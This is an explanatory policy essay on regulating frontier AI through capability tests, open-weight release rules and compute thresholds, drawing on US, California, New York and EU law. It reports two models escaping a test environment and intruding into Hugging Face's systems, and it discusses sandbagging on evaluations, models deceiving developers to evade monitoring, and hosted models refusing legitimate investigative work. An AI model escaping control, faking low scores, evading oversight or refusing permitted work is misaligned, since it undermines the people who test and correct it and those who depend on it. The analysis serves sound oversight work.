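# Separate rules for dangerous AI capabilities, open-weight release and access to computing power

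## Three things a government can regulate: capability, release and computing power

Governments that want to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence can regulate three things. The first is capability, meaning what a model can do, such as break into a hospital's computer network. The second is release, meaning whether the developer offers the model as an online service or publishes it as a file that anyone can download. The third is computing power, meaning the specialised chips that people need to build such models and, for many kinds of research, to study them. The three are connected, because a country that cannot get chips will have trouble building capable models, and everyone who downloads a published model gets its capabilities. People disagree about whether the three need separate rules, and much of that disagreement depends on technical facts about how developers make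 and distribute models.

The dispute concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and translate letters, though nobody built it for any one of those jobs. Because the frontier moves as the technology does, the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) defines it by capability, with no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power behind it. That definition suits a research report, but a statute usually needs something an official can check, so legislators often use measurable stand-ins for capability.

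### Training, weights and compute

A frontier model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers, called weights, that are set during training. The developer feeds the network an enormous quantity of text, images or sound, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the network's errors. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, the first and largest stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. In a later stage, called post-training, developers refine the model with chosen examples and feedback, partly to teach it to refuse dangerous requests.

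Training leaves the developer with a file of numbers. Anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model. They can also change it by fine-tuning, a much cheaper round of further training on examples they choose. Release is hard to regulate mostly because a file that is very expensive to produce can be copied for almost nothing.

The word "compute" covers both the chips and the calculations they perform. Training compute is narrower: the total number of arithmetic operations, abbreviated FLOP, that go into training a model. It grows with the number of weights, the amount of data and the number of times the network goes over that data. A figure that recurs in American rules is 10^26 operations. For a sense of scale, take a chip that performs 10^15 operations a second, about the speed of a leading AI chip of 2023. A hundred thousand of them perform 10^20 operations a second between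 them, and would reach 10^26 in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days, if they never idled. (In practice they idle a good deal, and the run takes longer.)

Regulators like compute because they can see it and count it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that data, algorithms and trained models are hard to control because they are easy to share. But large data centres are easy to detect, sellers can withhold chips, and a few companies dominate key steps of chip production. The argument is strong for the biggest training runs but weaker elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues themselves warn that some specialised models need little compute and could still be dangerous. The link between training compute and ability has also loosened since the paper appeared. Developers now get large gains by letting a model compute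 for longer when answering, and a count of training operations does not include that computation. They also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model, and so acquire abilities that somebody else paid to create.

### Four routes from a capability to its user

A foreign laboratory that wants the abilities of a frontier model can get them in four ways. It can buy chips and train a model, rent computers from a cloud company and train one there without moving hardware across a border, download the weights of a model that someone else has trained, or send requests over a network to a model that stays on its owner's servers. The essay *Behind the "Chinese Model Reference Line" Rumor* presents these as four channels for the same capability, and interprets recent American policy as a search for a new point of control each time a capability gets around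 the previous one. Some of the measures lapsed and others never took effect, so the history is less orderly than the essay suggests, but its list of channels is sound.

Hosted access means using a model on its owner's servers, usually through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive answers. A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights private, while an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Even sceptical observers put it about level with the best public models of early 2026, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Open Models, Closed Minds*.

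People often call such models "open source", which tends to overstate how much the developer has shared. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can modify the model but cannot rebuild it from scratch. The weights matter most for regulation because they are what a person needs to repurpose the model. Closed models vary too. Some stay inside the company, others are available through a chat application or an API, and a few developers let customers fine-tune a model without seeing its weights.

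### What a supplier can still do afterwards

A chip seller has little control over a chip after delivery. Sastry and colleagues discuss building remote controls into the hardware, but only as an idea to explore. A cloud company can ask who its customers are and can end a contract, but a customer who has already finished training and copied the weights keeps the model.

Hosted access leaves the supplier with far more control, as events in June 2026 showed. Anthropic, an American AI developer, offers a closed model called Fable 5. The company monitors how people use it and keeps customer data for 30 days so that staff can investigate attempts to get round its safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic can also refuse requests. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's account of separate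 classifiers that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, and pass them to a less capable model.

A company can also withdraw a model altogether. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans, which shows how blunt this control can be. While the models were offline, the company trained a new classifier to block a reported bypass technique (Anthropic, 2026). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that more than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access to Mythos 5 first, and that Fable 5 returned to the public days later,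 on 1 July.

None of this works on weights that people have already copied. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to install it, and users can fine-tune away the model's refusals and run it where no one is watching. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delist a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts delisting as a significant barrier to casual misusers, but not to motivated ones who have kept a copy or can find one elsewhere. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that people give up on enforcement too quickly, because a user still has to download the weights from a platform or run them on a cloud company's servers, and American law can reach both. That seems right for ordinary users and American firms. It does not hold for offshore facilities, as he accepts, and he proposes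 international cooperation to deal with those.

The difference between hosted and downloadable models is not absolute. Thieves can steal closed weights and run the model without the provider's controls. A rival can distil a hosted model through its ordinary interface. Refusals also hinder people with good reasons to ask. After two OpenAI models escaped their test environment in July 2026 and intruded into Hugging Face's infrastructure, the hosted models that Hugging Face first tried refused much of the investigative work, Brookings recounts, and its staff turned to Nvidia's version of the open-weight model GLM-5.2.

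### Differentiated, uniform, tiered and use-based rules

Differentiated regulation sets separate rules for capabilities, release and compute, each with its own trigger and duties. Uniform regulation applies one set of duties to every model above a given level of danger, regardless of who built it or how they release it. A law differentiates by release if its duties would change when a developer offered the same model for download instead of hosting it.

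A tiered law can still be uniform. It sorts models by size or risk within a single rule and adds duties at each tier. It might require nothing for a small university model, reports for a larger one and outside testing for the most capable. The law is uniform if these duties depend only on a model's capability, and it differentiates by release if they also depend on how the model is released. Özcan and colleagues call their proposal tiered, but it also differentiates by release, because the permitted degree of openness would depend on demonstrated safety.

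Use-based rules regulate what a person does. A law against computer intrusion applies to the intruder whether the tool was Kimi K3, a hosted model or no AI at all. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), addresses both capability and use. One section sets up government tests of models' cyber abilities, and the next directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

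A government regulates access to computing power when it forbids a chip sale or pays for researchers' computer time. When it requires a report on every model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, it is regulating models. The operation count is a proxy threshold for a danger that nobody has yet measured.

Actual positions often combine these types. In July 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for keeping powerful chips from China, for action against industrial-scale distillation, and for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. His package regulates compute separately, applies the same testing rule however a model is released, and exempts weaker models. MacCarthy also wants the same review for open and closed models. For now, the White House treats them differently. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in August that the administration's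 voluntary testing framework covers only closed models. That account relies on people who attended briefings, because the government had still not published the framework when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

Rules that are uniform in this sense impose the same duties on all developers, but those duties can still burden some more than others. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that a closed developer can comply with licensing or liability rules more easily than one that has given its weights away, because the closed developer keeps control of its model.

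### One model from chips to download

A hypothetical company outside the United States sets out to build a model called Osprey and orders 60,000 chips from an American supplier. An export rule can stop the sale, but the government must decide before Osprey exists, when nobody knows what it will be able to do. If the company rents computers instead, a rule can require the cloud provider to verify the customer's identity. Once the total number of operations used in training passes a legal threshold, the company must file a report, although Osprey may turn out to be harmless.

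Once training is finished, testers can measure what Osprey can do. They might measure uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools available. This is the first good opportunity to apply a rule based on how dangerous the model is. The government could ask for a pre-release review, or go further and require a licence, so that the company could not release Osprey until an authority permitted it. But the company's engineers may already be using Osprey every day by then, and a rule that applies only from release would not cover anything that goes wrong before it.

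Osprey then launches as a hosted service. Rules can require the company to monitor for misuse or refuse certain customers, and officials can tighten those rules later because the company can still change or stop the service. Nine months later, the company decides to publish the weights. Osprey's measured abilities haven't changed, so a capability rule that covers only the hosted version, with its safeguards on, gives officials no new grounds to act. Either the original tests must have covered a version with the safeguards removed, or a separate release rule must apply. The relevant measure is now marginal risk, the risk the release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible. This is also the last point at which refusing permission would keep the weights out of circulation.

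After publication, the law can still apply to hosting platforms, cloud companies and anyone who commits a crime with the model. A university group downloads Osprey to study its weaknesses but has no computer powerful enough to run it. A public compute programme, a state-funded scheme that gives researchers and others time on AI computers, could help. Like the export rule, such a programme is compute policy, but it supplies computing power rather than withholding it.

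### How the questions separated in the United States

In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips, with licensing rules that depended on a chip's performance, destination and intended use. Executive Order 14110 required reports from developers whose models reached 10^26 operations in training, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. President Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023 and President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration published a separate report on open weights, which advised the government to monitor them but not to restrict them at that time. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 told agencies to test models' cyber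 capabilities directly, against a classified benchmark, under a framework that is voluntary for developers.

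## What counts as a hazardous capability and how it is measured

A hazardous capability is an ability that would let an AI model cause severe harm or help someone else cause it. Examples include finding an unknown flaw in hospital software and writing a program to exploit it, or coaching an untrained person through growing a dangerous virus. A model can have such an ability for years without anyone using it, so a regulator who wants to act before harm occurs has to measure the ability itself.

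Hazardous capability is different from general ability, though the two tend to rise together. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* uses an index that combines many benchmark results into one number. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored about 154 on it (uncertainty range 151.5 to 158.4). Nobody could tell from that score whether Gemini 3 Pro can help with a nerve agent. A developer might filter the relevant chemistry out of a model's training data, and a small model built for biological sequences might fail most general tests and still be dangerous. The overlap is still large. Zhang (2026) points out in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the skills in biology, chemistry and programming that make frontier models valuable also seem to make them dangerous.

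A capability also differs from a tendency to misbehave, which researchers call a propensity. A model that could break into a server but never does so unprompted has the capability without the propensity. Propensity hardly matters for deliberate misuse, because the attacker supplies the bad intent and can often get round a refusal. Loss of control, where a model escapes the direction of its developer or user, requires both the capability and the propensity. Harm that has already happened is good evidence of a capability, but it comes late. When two OpenAI models intruded into Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026, they showed that they could do it, but Hugging Face had already been harmed.

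### Catastrophic risk in California and New York law

The two state laws start from the harm. The State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

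- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same figures and list, and adds that a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The governor signed the amendment containing this text on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

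The casualty threshold in California's SB 53 changed during drafting. A State Assembly committee analysis describes a version that set it at more than 100 people, and by September 2025 the Assembly was analysing a version that set it at 50. The change makes little difference to testing, since no test can distinguish a model that could help kill 60 people from one that could help kill 110. The threshold sets how bad an outcome developers should plan for.

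The wording on cyberattacks matters more. Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to write ransomware, directs every step itself and does $2 billion of damage. The second item on the list seems not to cover this attack, because people oversaw it, and neither of the other items applies. The list therefore covers a model that merely assists with a biological weapon but not one that merely assists with a cyberattack. The federal order of June 2026 avoids this gap because it deals with a model's cyber capabilities regardless of who directs their use.

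Both laws also exclude information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, so a model that repeats a textbook creates no catastrophic risk in the legal sense. This is a version of the marginal-risk test, except that the public source cannot be a foundation model (the laws' term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model). A developer therefore cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer.

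A separate category, the critical safety incident, covers events that have already occurred. Most of its entries require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception concerns propensity and doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Both laws require large developers to define thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and to publish a framework describing how they do it. Neither law sets a capability threshold itself. Both cover only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 stayed below that amount.

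### Building a threshold

A capability threshold is the level of measured ability at which a rule begins to apply. To set one, a tester first has to decide which attackers to consider. A chemistry graduate with $5,000 and three free months needs different help from a state weapons programme with its own laboratories, and a model might greatly help the graduate while adding nothing to the state programme. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time. Developers often leave these assumptions unstated, which makes their results hard to compare. The choice of attacker can also change whether a model is judged hazardous. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced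 state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

Automated tests put hundreds of questions or exercises to a model cheaply and can be rerun on the next one, but answering questions about laboratory work is not the same as doing it. In expert red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get dangerous help out of the model. This finds problems that a fixed list of questions would miss, but it is hard to repeat exactly. In August 2025, OpenAI tested its open-weight gpt-oss-120b on troubleshooting and the unwritten know-how of biology. The best models in the comparison scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. These scores do not show that a novice with one of those models could work like an expert.

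The tester then has to draw out the model's best performance, a step known as elicitation. A model that refuses to answer scores zero even if it could do the task, so testers use a version without refusals, or train the refusals away. They also supply tools, try different instructions and allow repeated attempts. A model that succeeds one time in ten has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries. Which figure to use depends on the attacker's situation. Someone attacking a server can see at once which attempt worked, whereas someone growing a virus may lose weeks and materials on each failure.

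Someone must then choose the cut-off, which is probably the least scientific step. Many developers have written safety policies that promise specific safeguards if a model reaches a certain level, but a score alone doesn't show how dangerous a model is. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can rank models without measuring the distance between them. A rise from 45% to 55% might mean very little, or it might mean the model can now solve the one step that used to stop every amateur. A cut-off of 50% is therefore only a convention until someone shows what people can actually do with a model that reaches it.

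The last step is to add a safety margin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, distinguishes red lines, which are unacceptable outcomes, from yellow lines, which are early warnings that call for stronger safeguards. It would set the yellow line lower for a model whose weights will be public, because the developer cannot add protection after release.

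### Uplift studies

The usual design of an uplift study comes from medicine. Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups, one with ordinary tools such as a search engine and the other with the same tools plus the model, and compare how many in each group complete the task. The difference between the groups measures how much the model adds, which the model's own test score cannot measure.

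Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report one of the larger trials, run in a physical laboratory between June and August 2025. They had 153 novices attempt tasks that together resemble the work of building a virus from genetic material. Of the novices with language models, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. Those percentages represent about four people and five people, so the comparison is weaker evidence than the size of the trial suggests. The group with models did better on cell culture, a single step, at 68.8% against 55.3%, though chance could explain the gap. Across all the tasks, the researchers estimated that having a model multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped moderately or not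 at all.

Anthropic got a more worrying result the same year when it asked people to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to its system card for Claude Opus 4, plans by participants using that model scored about 63%, against 25% for those with only the internet, an uplift of roughly two and a half times. The two findings are compatible, because language models are best at writing, and someone with a good plan still has to do the laboratory work. The laboratory trial seems the better guide for a threshold meant to prevent deaths, but it took a summer to run, and the models it tested were well behind the frontier by the time the results came out. Neither trial can establish how much a model from December 2026 would help someone acquire a biological weapon.

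### When the score falls near the line

Suppose a regulator sets the cut-off at 50% of tasks, and a model passes 18 of 40, or 45%. The 40 tasks are only a sample of those an attacker might face, and a different 40 would have produced a somewhat different score. The standard error of a proportion p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n), which here is √(0.45 × 0.55/40), or about 0.079. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 30% to 60%, so the model's true success rate could easily be on either side of the cut-off.

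By this formula, a result from 15 to 25 passes does not settle the question. Adding tasks narrows the interval slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. Separating a score of 45% from a cut-off of 50% would take about 380 tasks, and a good task in biology or computer intrusion can take an expert days to write. The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. If they all depend on the same trick, they give less information than independent tasks would, and the formula understates the uncertainty.

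A regulator could allow for this uncertainty with a safety margin, which would miss fewer dangerous models but cause more false alarms. Suppose the rule applied to any model that passes 15 tasks or more. A model with a true success rate of exactly 50% would then escape the rule about one time in 25, but a model with a true rate of 35%, well short of the cut-off, would trigger it more than two times in five. This trade-off seems reasonable where the rule only requires further testing, but it is much harder to defend where the rule bans a release.

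Even a very precise score could leave a dangerous ability undetected. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but a failure may mean only that the testers asked badly.

### Hidden ability, added tools and skills with two uses

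A low score may also mean that the model failed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This could happen if the model can recognise a test and has some reason to score low. The statistics above don't address this problem, since a larger set of tasks would only measure the faked score more precisely. Testers can train the model briefly on similar tasks and check whether its score rises more than so little training should allow, or compare its results on hazardous tasks with its results on harmless ones of similar difficulty. Neither check is conclusive. Sandbagging also means that capability can't be fully separated from propensity, because an accurate measurement of what a model can do depends partly on how it tends to behave. Under SB 53, a developer that caught a model faking a low score might have to report it, provided the test was not designed to provoke deception and the episode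 demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.

What a model can do also depends on the tools attached to it. A model that can only chat may fail at an intrusion that it completes easily with a terminal, a scanner and a program that feeds each error message back to it. Tests should therefore measure the model together with the best tools an attacker could plausibly attach. Those tools improve after the test, so a model can cross a threshold without any change to its weights. Tse and colleagues treat the deployment environment as a separate part of the risk for a similar reason. In practice, a threshold needs a date for retesting as well as a number. The state laws exclude harm from a model combined with other software only if the model made no material contribution, so the use of added tools does not by itself excuse the developer.

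Some skills serve defenders and attackers equally, and finding software flaws is the clearest example. Executive Order 14409, in the Federal Register, sets up tests of cyber ability and also directs officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access, where appropriate, to the models that reach the threshold. Zhang gives the pessimistic view that an attacker needs one success while a defender must guard every entrance, and cites early polling of experts that leans towards the attacker in the short term. But a defender who repairs a flaw closes it to every attacker at once. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how quickly people install repairs, which no test of the model can measure. A high cyber score is a good reason to let defenders have the model first, but by itself it is a weak reason to withhold the model from everyone.

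### Public thresholds and the classified cyber benchmark

The order also made the federal threshold secret. It told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA to develop a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the NSA director decides which models qualify. A designated model can then undergo a voluntary government review before release. After a White House meeting with AI companies on 4 August, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that the criteria remained unclear.

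Keeping this kind of test secret has advantages. Public tasks tend to end up in training data, and later models then score well from memory. A detailed list of the intrusions the NSA considers most dangerous would also help attackers. And the agency can build secret tasks from flaws and methods it could never publish.

Because of this secrecy, a company cannot predict during training whether its model will qualify, although the order lets it ask the government and lets agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Outside researchers cannot find out how many tasks the benchmark contains, how hard the testers tried to draw out a model's abilities, or whether a model passed by a wide margin or by a single task. Five Democratic senators reportedly wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask for the specific standards. The secrecy also matters because designation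 affects who gets early access to a model, and the order gives no criteria for choosing those partners, according to A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*.

California publishes its definition of catastrophic risk and requires large developers to publish their frameworks, but each company chooses its own thresholds and may redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. Under SB 53, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definition of a frontier model, it must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the definition will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it. These are good criteria for comparing the California and federal systems, and the federal benchmark does badly on both. A government could avoid much of this by publishing the kinds of ability it tests, the sample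 size and the margin of error, while keeping the tasks secret.

### The proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits on AI development with a very different shared measure, perplexity, according to Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, two of the company's founders, took up the idea of limits. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people as a way to keep people in charge. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismissed this as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is fair if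 each company judges its own safeguards, but too harsh if the safeguards required are demanding.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values meaning better predictions. The model reads a passage one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. If it assigned probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N to the tokens that actually came next, its log-perplexity is −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N, and its perplexity is e raised to that power. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing blindly among eight options. The debate also uses the term "pretraining loss", which is the log-perplexity of the raw model after the first stage of training.

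Measuring log-perplexity on a long text averages over millions of predictions, which almost eliminates the sampling error that affects a test with 40 tasks. It can also still show improvement after models get every question on a test right. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out portion of the company's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A regulator watching only final benchmark scores might have missed such a clear change.

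Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. The main one is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the figures, which use Anthropic's internal score for general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, yet score 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 first and let the more capable o3 through.

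Kaplan also argues that developers could very easily game the measure by changing the training so that the loss gets worse but the model stays just as capable. He says a limit that covered only pretraining would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people intended. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning, and according to 凤凰网科技 it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

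The comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is a strong objection to using loss as the only measure. But Pachocki proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two companies' positions are closer than they appear in the exchange. Kaplan would add the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last reflects his particular worry about AI systems improving their successors without human oversight.

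A more basic problem with using perplexity in a law about weapons or intrusions is that it measures general ability. Two models with the same perplexity can differ greatly in what they know about viruses if one developer removed that material from the training data. Perplexity also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI's figures come from its own code, and another company's figures would be comparable only if both companies tested on the same passages and scored them in the same way. A government might reasonably use a perplexity limit to decide when to examine a new model more closely, but it would still need to test what the model can do.

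## Compute, cost and company size as stand-ins for danger

Testing what a model can do, or how well it predicts text, requires a trained model. Legislators often want a rule to apply sooner, so most laws on frontier AI use a proxy threshold, which stands in for a direct measure of danger. The usual proxies are training compute, the cost of training and the developer's revenue. A company knows roughly how much compute it will use before training begins, because it has to reserve the chips, and its accountants already track its revenue. Officials can check either figure without expertise in a scientific field such as virology.

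Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made the best-known case for using compute as a stand-in for danger in 2024. They argued that it correlates with capability and risk, that developers can measure it early, and that outsiders can verify it. But Sara Hooker argued the same year, in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, that the link between compute and risk was uncertain and changing fast, so the thresholds governments had chosen would probably fail. Both papers came out before September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. Since then the two sides have moved closer. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), Erben, Negele and colleagues, including Heim, still called compute the best proxy available before a model's release, but acknowledged that its link with capability had weakened.

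### The thresholds in law

| Rule | Trigger | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: general-purpose model | More than 10^23 operations, and the model generates language, or images or video from text | Commission guideline, not binding |
| EU AI Act: systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations | In force, as a presumption |
| EU AI Act: modified model | Modification takes more than a third of the original training compute | Commission guideline, not binding |
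| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; 10^20 operations a second for a computing cluster | Rescinded January 2025 |
| US export rule for closed weights | 10^26 operations | Dropped May 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force |
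| New York RAISE Act | Same figures as SB 53 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on models with "systemic risk", chiefly those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in this group unless its provider shows otherwise. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the provider must supply evidence, such as benchmark results, and cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as having systemic risk because of its tested abilities, its number of users or the tools it can access.

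The American state laws have no such adjustment. A model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train is not a frontier model under California's SB 53, whatever it can do. But California and New York combine two proxies, compute and revenue. A model counts as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

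In the EU, a company that modifies someone else's model can become legally responsible for the result. The Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original took 3.6 × 10^25 operations, the cutoff is 1.2 × 10^25. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a third of the legal threshold instead. For a systemic-risk model, that is about 3.3 × 10^24, nearly three-quarters lower than the cutoff in this example.

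Ordinary fine-tuning falls far below both numbers. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "only in exceptional circumstances". The rule is based on the assumption that the more compute is used to modify a model, the more its behaviour changes. That is reasonable for adding broad new knowledge, but not for removing safeguards. Fine-tuning a 400-billion-parameter model on ten million tokens is probably more than enough to train away its refusals, and it takes less than a millionth of the compute used to train the original.

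### Estimating training compute

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters (for this purpose, the weights) and D the number of tokens in the training text, counting repeats. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training takes for each token. Reading the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and then working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

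Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations. The EU presumes that this model poses a systemic risk, while California does not count it as a frontier model. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on the same amount of text takes only 2.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. The formula gives the same result even if the small model was trained on the large one's outputs and can do much of what the large one can.

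Training compute depends as much on the amount of text as on the size of the model. One of the Commission's examples has 3.8 billion parameters and was trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which took fewer than 10^23 operations. Another has only 600 million parameters but exceeds that threshold because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. In mixture-of-experts models, only part of the network handles each token, so N in the formula should include only the parameters in use. A trillion-parameter model that uses 30 billion parameters per token therefore takes about as much compute as a 30-billion-parameter model that uses all of its parameters, if both are trained on the same amount of text.

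A developer can instead estimate compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The Commission applies this method to an image model that took 200,000 chip-hours. At half of a top speed of 3 × 10^14 operations a second, the total is about 10^23 operations. Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both estimates, since a large gap between them would expose a mistake or a false report.

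The Commission accepts either method if the provider judges the result accurate to within 30%. A company could therefore report 9 × 10^24 in good faith when the true figure was 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The margin matters little for a model ten times larger, but it gives a developer near the threshold some room to choose which figure to report.

### Deciding which operations to count

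The argument for a compute threshold has three premises: officials can count compute reliably, more compute produces a more capable model, and a more capable model is more dangerous. Counting compute is harder than the formula suggests, because developers do a lot of work besides the main training run.

As a general rule, the European Commission says a provider should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes compute used to generate private training data, even data the provider discards. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100. It need not count safety testing, failed experiments that only taught its staff something, or the generation of data that anyone can obtain. If it distills a model from a stronger "teacher" model, it can also leave out the compute that trained the teacher.

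*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends that developers count everything they spend on a project, including abandoned branches and any teacher model, meaning a model whose outputs help train another. The only exemptions would be work done purely for safety and open resources obtained free from others. The paper argues that broader exemptions would lead developers to shift their spending into exempt activities. It cites DeepSeek's report that its V3 model cost under $6 million, which left out the cost of the reasoning model from which V3 had partly learned. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has recommended a narrower count that leaves out abandoned branches.

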